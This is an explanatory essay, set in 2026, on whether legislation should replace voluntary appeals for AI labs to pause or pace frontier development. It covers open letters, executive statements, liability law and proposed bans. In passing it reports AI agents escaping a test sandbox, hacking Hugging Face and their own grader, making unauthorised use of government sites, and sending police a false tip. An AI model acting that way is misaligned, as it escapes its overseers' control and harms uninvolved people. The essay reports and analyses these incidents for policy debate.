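# Should laws replace voluntary calls to pause AI development?

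## What the calls for a pause ask, and of whom

Since March 2023, AI researchers, company executives and campaigners have repeatedly called for work on the most capable AI systems to slow down or stop for a while. The calls differ in what would stop, for how long, and whom they address, and people now dispute whom they should address. Someone who wants AI development to slow and has influence with a prominent researcher or chief executive can ask that person to hold back by cancelling a training run, delaying a model or resigning. They can also ask the person to use their standing to get a law passed that makes everyone hold back, including people who would not respond to a voluntary appeal.

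The requests for voluntary restraint and for law are often made together. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes the advice some critics now give to employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world. The advice is to stop working there immediately, then explain their concerns to the world's media and governments. Leaving is a form of restraint, and talking to governments is at least a first step toward law. But a person can do either without the other, as when an executive lobbies for a statute while training the next model at full speed, or a researcher quits and never speaks to a legislator. Campaigners have limited time and attention, so they have to decide which request to press harder.

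### What would stop, and who else would stop

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. In late 2026 those companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The frontier is awkward to write rules about because it moves quickly. A proposal that set its ceiling at the best model of 2023 would now apply to many systems that nobody considers advanced.

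A pause is a temporary stop to training or releasing models above a stated level of capability or computing power, while work below that level continues. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, without stopping development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), distinguished the two in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A moratorium is a stop across a whole field, declared by its members or by a government. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. Many of the people who called for a slowdown in 2026 feared that this would make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

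Pauses also differ in who else has to stop. In a unilateral pause, one company stops whatever its rivals do. In a conditional pause, a company promises to stop if its rivals verifiably do the same, and keeps working until they do. In a coordinated pause, several companies agree to stop.

Not all proposals fit these categories. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a unilateral pause that the company can reverse. One company stops its frontier training runs, defined in a way that suits its own teams, and moves the staff to product work and alignment (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend). If no other company follows, it resumes training. This company takes a risk before any other does, whereas a company that has made a conditional promise has given up nothing yet. But Irving doubts that such a promise is easier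 to obtain, because keeping it would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which he thinks companies seldom do.

Countries can stop unilaterally too. The essayist Scott Alexander coined the abbreviation SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", to name a strategy he opposes. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition under which employees should quit, companies should stop, and a country such as the United States should restrict AI whether or not China does. A federal statute would bind every American company at once, so it would have the same effect as a coordinated pause among them, but it would still be unilateral with respect to China.

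### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known call on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a coordinated pause that would be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. By 5 May, 27,565 people had signed, and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known academics in the field.

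Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute's staff clarified the proposal in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The pause would apply only to the largest training runs, which very few developers could carry out. Existing products could stay on the market, and other AI research could continue. To decide which models counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", the staff suggested setting a threshold for the total computation used in a training run. They thought companies might agree to a pause because they believed the leading developers would like one but felt pressure to keep up with one another. A public commitment by all of them, the staff argued, would relieve that pressure. They also said six months was too short for any other country to catch up.

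The letter also called for government action, which people remember less well. If the companies could not bring about a pause quickly, the signatories wrote, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". They did not define "quickly" or name a government. They also wanted developers to work with policymakers on many further measures, including new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm from AI, and public money for safety research. The institute conceded that these measures would take longer than six months. The letter thus treated law both as a fallback if companies did not pause and as something to work on during the pause.

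The signatories also briefly raised the idea of pacing. They quoted OpenAI's earlier remark that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and replied that this point had come.

No company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter. He also complained that the final version lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. A year after the letter, the institute observed that companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure to train even larger models. OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

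The letter's failure to bring about a pause is weaker evidence against appeals to companies than it looks. No frontier company had agreed to pause, so none broke a promise. The institute's list of its most prominent signatories includes three research scientists from DeepMind and the chief executive of Stability AI, a smaller developer, but nobody who ran OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. The episode is good evidence that tens of thousands of signatures, mostly from outside the leading companies, do not stop those companies, but it did not test a pause that their own heads had promised. The letter may have had more effect on governments, which it treated as the fallback, since press coverage later in 2023 credited it with creating new urgency inside them.

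Bill Gates objected that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for decades, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite stop. In 2026, Amodei argued that safety researchers would have had little use for the extra months, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared doing safety research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

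### How the request changed

In October 2025 the institute tried again with a short statement, whose signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly all domains. Instead of a fixed period, they set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that the work could go ahead safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio and Wozniak signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern machine learning, joined them, as did people from well outside the field, such as Richard Branson, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

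A company can decline to build something but cannot prohibit its rivals from building it, so the prohibition sought in the 2025 statement requires law. The 2023 letter relied on law only in part. The 2025 signatories also wanted to rule out a kind of system that did not yet exist, whereas the 2023 signatories wanted to stop the next model.

In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the companies. The London Mercury's *AI firm urges coordinated slowdown if risks become too high* reports that in early June Anthropic called for more coordination in the industry, so that developers could slow down or pause if the technology began to pose significant risks. Later accounts tended to omit this condition. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which draws on the news agencies AFP and Reuters, describes a call "to slow or suspend development".

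On 28 July employees of the frontier companies followed with a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,134 signatures at launch and 1,386 by September. They addressed only the US government, asking it to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing everyone together do not yet exist. They wanted the option to slow down later but, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, did not ask anyone to slow down at that point.

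Amodei signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it officially. The signatories had considerable power over the pace of their own companies' work, yet they were asking a government for help. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, explained why in a comment beneath the letter, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved, but the joint statement doesn't commit anyone to that.

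That same summer, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision, had escaped their closed environment during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and, by Amodei's account, tried to hack the system that was grading them.

### September 2026

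On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, first at OpenAI and then for some months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

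Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. This time senior colleagues agreed in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported. (The fuller wording, which the software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, gives, is a little softer: Anthropic was trying its best and had no plan that was "clearly on track".)

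Coxon held back his own work by resigning. It was less obvious what he wanted from everyone else, but in the sixth of his seven posts, which paddo quotes, he suggested that the remedy might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Probably only a government could impose such a ban. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that warnings like Coxon's leave the public unsure what to do next, which is slightly unfair to him given that suggestion.

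The heads of the companies responded within the week. Berkowitz (2026) gives the sequence for Saturday 12 September in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and about an hour later Musk quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details still needed work. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, which asked for much more. Berkowitz was surprised by his support and describes him as having stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which may be true of 2026 but not of 2023.

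Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, both at Anthropic and elsewhere. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which had hurt nobody and done little damage. But he thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe, and he worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

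What the executives had agreed to do is less clear. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and that Altman said OpenAI would give evaluators access too. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to a slower pace only after someone sets that pace, and none of the four men had offered a figure. Berkowitz remarked that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. A harsher critic, paddo, argued that Amodei had accepted Coxon's account of the problem but proposed the opposite response, since Coxon had floated a ban and Amodei proposed to keep building.

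The request became milder as the people making it became more powerful. In 2023, a group of mostly outsiders asked for a full stop to development beyond GPT-4. In 2026, the people who could order a stop at their own companies asked for a slower pace, and Amodei wanted government support for the coordination that would hold rivals to that pace. The two requests are not opposites, because a slower pace and a temporary ban would both delay a company's work.

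There are four main positions on what to ask for next. The first is that companies should slow down without a new law, which David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do late on 12 September. The second is that law should replace appeals to companies, as in the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced later that month. The third is Amodei's plan, in which voluntary steps lead to law. The fourth is that the United States should not slow down by either route. President Trump leaned towards this position on 13 September, when he told reporters that the country was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Times of Israel.

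## The case that companies should slow down without a new law

David Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace on 12 September, he told them the same night to go ahead and slow down. He wrote on X that the two companies are the frontier, so they could prevent superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

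The U.S. Treasury Secretary opposed giving AI companies anything in return for slowing down. He rejected an antitrust waiver, which would let rival companies discuss safety and pace without fear of a collusion case, as a way to "form a cartel". He also rejected a process in which a government agency would have to approve a model before its release. He wrote that the companies didn't need an approval process that "supersedes product liability", the law that makes a manufacturer pay when its defective product hurts someone. He argued that if the companies insisted on their preferred regulatory framework before slowing down, it "will look like blackmail of the public and the political system" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*).

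The blackmail charge is hard to rebut. An executive who believes the next model could cause a catastrophe has a reason not to train it, whatever Congress does. Sacks doesn't share that belief. "I think this is becoming a panic," he told reporters for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. But his argument doesn't require him to share it, because his point is that people who do should act on it.

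The usual reply is that one company's restraint prevents nothing if another company trains the same model. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, its backers might well replace him, and that if he succeeded, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek would carry on. Sacks could answer that two companies were far enough ahead for their restraint to matter. That answer has become less convincing, because by 13 October Meta was saying that its new model, Muse Wonder, had reached the frontier (Kahn, 2026, *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*).

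"Free to slow down" is also truer of one company than of two. Sacks told them to *agree* not to build superintelligence while refusing the waiver that might protect such an agreement. Nine days later, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), an antitrust suit accused four companies of coordinating a slowdown. (OpenAI's policy chief had said that week that the company did not think it needed a waiver.)

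Sacks also thinks companies have business reasons for restraint, since the market already punishes unsafe products. This is plausible for some kinds of caution, because a bank won't buy an agent that might break into another bank, but it is much less plausible for delay. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI whom Willison (2026) quotes, pointed out in June that developers recover much of a model's training cost in its first few months on the market. After that, competitors catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay uses up part of the short period when margins are high. Ball was objecting to government-imposed delays, but a voluntary delay costs a company the same revenue.

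### How the threat of a lawsuit is meant to work

Sacks's position therefore depends heavily on liability, and he has allies on that point. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". A week later, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quoted him as telling the AI companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility". Even Josh Marshall, who counts Sacks among "the evil guys", wrote in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* that liability was a key issue, because big technology companies have long left other people to bear the costs of their products.

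Suppose an AI agent crashes a hospital's emergency department, an example Senator Josh Hawley used at a hearing on 30 September. If the hospital sues the developer, it must show that the agent caused the harm, and it needs a legal ground for making the developer pay. Under negligence, the ordinary ground in American law, the hospital must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under product liability, it generally has to prove that the product was defective. Under strict liability in its purest form, it has to prove neither. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any injuries the tiger causes, however good the cage was.

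If the hospital wins, the court orders damages that match its losses. A developer that fears such a bill will want insurance, and its insurer has reason to charge more for risky practices or to require safeguards. A developer that expects all this should spend money on caution before anyone is hurt, as long as each extra dollar saves more than a dollar in expected damages and premiums. This approach appeals to Sacks in large part because no official has to decide in advance what counts as safe.

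Supporters disagree about how strict the liability rule should be. In *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, Uren (2026) thinks the recent hacking incidents look like foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented, and he cites a test in May in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. If he is right, negligence law may be enough for cases like these. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that some of the risk would remain however careful a developer was, as with dynamite blasting, so developers should pay for harm regardless of care. He adds that this would spare juries from deciphering cutting-edge research. But courts have traditionally applied strict liability of this kind to physical injury and property damage, and stolen data may not qualify.

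Liability can also be too broad. Mowshowitz, in *AI #138 Part 2*, argues that if developers had to pay whenever a chatbot's advice turned out badly, they probably could not offer even heavily restricted chatbots. Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI, which other people can modify and run beyond the developer's control. This complicates an argument that Erick Erickson made for Sacks's side in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He argued that audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb and a startup can't, whereas liability grows with what a product does. (Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column.) But a small developer with one widely copied open model might prefer the audit, since its liability could be large.

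### Losses too large to pay, and harms that nobody can sue over

Bankruptcy limits what a lawsuit can take from a company, so it also limits how much caution the threat of a lawsuit can induce. In an invented example, a developer can pay at most $100 billion, and a safeguard would remove a 1 percent chance of an accident. If the accident would cost $50 billion, the safeguard saves the developer $500 million in expected damages and is worth the same amount to the public. If the accident would cost $5 trillion, the safeguard is worth $50 billion to the public but only $1 billion to the developer, which can't lose more than it has. A developer that thought only about damages would then refuse to spend $2 billion on the safeguard. Insurance doesn't close a gap of that size, because insurers go bankrupt too, and nobody would be left to sue after an accident that killed everyone.

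The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial fix in which courts would add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was also running a risk too large to insure. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe made payment impossible. The proposal is ingenious, but it only works if smaller accidents come first and juries can put a price on disasters that haven't happened.

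Some harms are also unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications on a State Department website and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The visa forms were incomplete and the police system flagged the tip as spam, so nobody had losses worth suing over. Yet a safety regime should pick up warnings like an agent doing unauthorised things on government systems. Other harms are spread thinly over millions of people. A bill that Hawley wrote and Senator Richard Blumenthal co-sponsored would have the Department of Energy assess risks including "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). It is hard to imagine who would sue over the erosion of healthy labour markets,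 or whom they would sue.

The Hugging Face break-in, which did much to change Amodei's mind, only partly fits Sacks's argument. Hugging Face is an identifiable victim, but OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, before anyone had sold anything. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) lists a developer's internal use of its models among the limits on product liability. Negligence law could still apply. OpenAI now faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, though *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

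Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale, is the most useful critic here because he thinks negligence law is well suited to AI and wants courts to strengthen it. For instance, when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, he would let the victim's case go to a jury without further proof of carelessness. He still concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". A developer that investigates a new danger and records its findings creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so fear of lawsuits gives it a reason not to investigate. Since the public relies on developers to find these dangers first, he also wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

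Legislators can also remove liability. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to shield AI developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Sacks's argument relies most on liability in those cases. People who agree with him therefore still have to watch for state bills that would limit it, even if they never ask for a new law.

### The European version

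From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. Claimants must show that the software was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts may presume the defect or the causal link when the technology makes either excessively difficult to prove, which should help claimants who can't inspect the model.

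Only individuals can claim under these strict liability rules, mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. Hugging Face could not use them to recover the costs of a break-in, because it is a company.

Europe is a poor precedent for relying on lawsuits alone. Constantin is only half right to present it as having reached the same conclusion as Sacks. Europe chose strict liability for software, but it also regulates AI directly. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models before any harm occurs, and LawAI, a legal research institute, calls it the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically to govern AI.

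### Using the laws that already exist

People on the left have made a separate argument against new legislation. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (The American Prospect), Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They thought mass panic after Coxon's resignation was the worst possible setting for making policy. They also suspected that the companies might want a slowdown because they were quickly using up investors' money, and they saw the proposed coordination between companies as the start of a cartel. Sacks would agree about the cartel, but he relies on private lawsuits and the market, whereas Wimbish and Dayen want public authorities to use their existing powers.

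Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators at Hawley's hearing that the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive business practices, and that state courts can apply old principles of liability to new situations. Criminal hacking law is a worse fit because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human hackers in mind.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI companies operate in a lawless space, but a weaker one to people who want development to slow, because none of these laws limits how capable a model may be or how quickly a company may build the next one. A regulator could punish a company for deceiving customers about its safeguards and still leave it free to double the size of its next training run. Ohm didn't think existing law was enough, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Hawley was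 also planning a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment.

### The race to the top

In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a more hopeful account of how companies might improve without being forced to, which he calls the "Race to the Top". A company adopts a responsible practice and becomes known for it. People who care about the practice choose to work there, and Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals then copy the practice, and the whole industry becomes safer.

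His evidence is mostly his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion because he founded Anthropic on this theory. Still, events in the autumn of 2026 fit the theory reasonably well. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators within a day, and by the end of the month the White House was encouraging similar steps across the industry. It is unclear whether recruits had anything to do with this. Coxon's public resignation, only four days before the promises, may have had more influence.

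The theory seems to work better for some practices than for others. A company gives up little by admitting an evaluator and can keep its technical lead, but it may lose that lead if it slows down. Amodei concedes that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, and that staying ahead also accelerates the field. So a company that slows down far enough to fall behind would lose some of the influence it was counting on to make others follow. Recruits might admire it, but customers could buy a better model elsewhere.

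Amodei does not think the race to the top is enough. He writes that the race to the bottom is "very real", and most of the November essay outlines federal legislation, along with steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily in the meantime.

### What companies can do that legislators can't

The most obvious advantage of voluntary restraint is that a company can act faster than Congress. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators on the morning he published his essay, and by November the company was working with them. But a chief executive can move this fast only because the decision binds one company, and the danger Amodei describes comes from several.

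Companies also know more about their models than any legislator does, and a legislator's rule could easily prohibit something harmless and miss what matters. But the companies' knowledge has had large gaps. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that its own agents had breached Hugging Face, which by then had contacted the FBI. Anthropic told the authorities about the visa forms and the murder tip months after the events, apparently because it had only recently found them in its logs.

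A voluntary rule is easy to revise, which is valuable in a fast-moving field. A company can tighten its rule the day after a bad test result. It can also loosen the rule just as quickly when a rival releases something better, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it is fixing a bad rule or backing away from its commitment. Senator Andy Kim had a similar worry about the safety commitments that executives signed at the White House on 29 September, which Trump called "morally binding". Kim wanted some outside input to ensure that they were "not just empty declarations".

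For Sacks, the main advantage of voluntary restraint is probably that it creates no new state power. In August, Fortune (2026) reported his warning that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval and that a technology "too powerful to centralize" would end up under central control. Fortune's writer replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation, and repeated Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more rules than OpenAI does. The writer conceded that this has been less true since California passed its law on frontier AI.

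The government has also intervened without a statute. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House ordered frontier companies to report any known incidents of this kind immediately. Its earlier requests had been nominally voluntary, but Kahn describes a strong implication that companies that refused would face restrictions on releasing their products. Such a company already answers to the state, but without the published criteria or right of appeal that a statute could provide.

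## The case that law should replace appeals to companies

On 23 September 2026, eleven days after the heads of the leading companies agreed that AI development should slow down, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders said that "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", as Stan reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

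Supporters of this view think asking companies for restraint is a mistake even if the companies agree. They argue that companies are badly placed to judge whether to pause, can drop their promises, and never had the right to make the decision. A company could fully answer any one of these objections without answering the other two.

### Judges in their own case

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described the conflict of interest five days after Amodei's essay. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, concedes more than most critics do, since he believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. The company was also promoting a potential market of $30 trillion and had just made a profit two quarters in a row.

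The conflict of interest matters even if nobody is lying. Someone has to decide, often from ambiguous test results, whether the next model is safe enough to train, and an executive whose revenue depends on speed will find it easier to believe that it is. Karpf thinks the same bias affects which safety measures a company proposes. He believes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way.

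Karpf's main example is Amodei's promise to admit outside assessors, known as embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that the monitoring works because it is backed by large fines. An invited evaluator can write a critical report, but the company decides what to do about it.

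Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator paid a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and that one paid the full amount will be getting the money from the company's own funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

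The point about penalties is stronger than the point about pay. Government examiners earn far less than $400,000 too, so a statute wouldn't stop them from leaving for the companies they examine. But the statute could stop a company from sending an examiner away, and penalize it for ignoring one.

Anthropic's dealings with METR, the non-profit evaluator that Amodei had named as an example, support the narrower claim. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The company reaches this threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, plausibly because of AI's contribution. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work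 on the estimate, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold already. Anthropic had said that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

Karpf's prediction of capture looks too pessimistic here, since METR was willing to publish something awkward for Anthropic. But Anthropic had written the threshold, and only Anthropic could declare that the threshold had been met. It did so on 10 November.

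Karpf is less convincing when he says that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. By Karpf's own account, Amodei wants the government to mandate testing and audits across the industry. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic already carries out these tests and audits still stands, because a company that helps write its own requirements will probably meet them.

### Promises that a company can drop

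Sanders and Casar cite three AI companies' promises to stop. Meta said in 2025 that it would "stop development", and OpenAI said that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, if its safeguards fell behind. None of the three has taken meaningful steps to back up these promises, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

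This is a little unfair, since a company that believes its safeguards are keeping up hasn't broken its promise. But the company decides whether they are keeping up, and it can also rewrite the condition for pausing. Anthropic's 2023 promise was part of a policy whose latest version took effect in July 2026. Congress can rewrite a statute too, but it has to vote on the change in public.

A company can also withdraw cooperation without rewriting any policy. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, investigated. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes in an appeal to Congress that OpenAI chose whether to allow the investigation and set its timeline and scope (Carson, 2026, *The people building the most powerful AI*). OpenAI could refuse the next request, and the public might never learn that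 anyone had asked.

Casar said that letting companies make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). That is an exaggeration, because many industries rely partly on voluntary standards, but it is closer to the truth for industries whose accidents kill bystanders, such as aviation and nuclear power.

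Executives have supplied some of the best evidence for this side. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in March 2026, quotes several of them. Musk said in December 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could. In January, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and in February, Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. A law that stopped everyone would meet the conditions Hassabis and Amodei set, but a federal statute would not reach the other countries they had in mind.

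### Who has the right to decide

Some supporters of legislation would object to an AI company deciding how much risk everyone else should bear, even if the company had no commercial pressure, excellent judgement and a perfect record of keeping its word. In the September announcement, Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

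This objection is about authority, so a good safety record does not answer it. The objection also applies to decisions that campaigners for a pause would welcome. A chief executive who stopped all work tomorrow would still be deciding for everyone, including patients who might have benefited from the next model.

People who accept the principle can still disagree about the remedy. Sanders has also proposed that the public take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which would give the government voting shares. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author agree that the concentration of power among a few technology owners is the most urgent risk from AI, but they reject the stock plan.

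A harder problem is that elected leaders may prefer to develop AI quickly. On 22 September, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Supporters of a ban can reply that Congress has never decided the matter. But if Congress debated it and voted for rapid development, anyone relying on democratic authority alone would have to argue instead that rapid development is dangerous.

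### From reporting rules to a full stop

Supporters of legislation want very different laws. Carson does not ask for a pause. He wants companies to report serious incidents during internal training and testing, and to preserve the logs instead of resetting them. He also wants guaranteed access for independent auditors, working with government examiners, and binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. He argues that the most dangerous models are those that companies are still training and testing, which the public never sees. His demands would not limit how fast a company could train its next model, but they would make it harder to hide what happened during training and testing.

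PauseAI, a protest movement that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants governments to temporarily pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems and create an international safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Governments would then permit training only if developers could guarantee safety, and deployment only if a model had no dangerous capabilities. Nobody can yet guarantee the safety of a frontier model, so the pause could last a long time.

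Meindertsma wants binding treaties. He cites the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the ban on blinding laser weapons as proof that governments can agree on such treaties. PauseAI's supporters still appeal to individuals, though. At a San Francisco protest in May 2024, some of them held signs that read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience."

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, joined the calls for a pause on 6 December 2026. In an interview that Popli reported in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (2026), she called for an immediate halt to developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She cited national security, whereas PauseAI mainly cites the risk of extinction. She also proposed a bipartisan committee of both houses, modelled on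 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress established in 1946 to oversee civilian and military uses of nuclear technology.

Part of Slotkin's list is easier to write into law because it covers physical things. Legislators can define a data centre fairly easily, while they can argue for months about which models count as "most advanced". But a halt to construction would also affect data centres unrelated to frontier AI, unless the law exempted them.

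### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders and Casar bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence. According to Stan, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or one that could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or loss of power.

The sponsors seem to have tightened the first definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had included any system that could "match or exceed" people across "a broad range" of domains. A current frontier model arguably fits that description.

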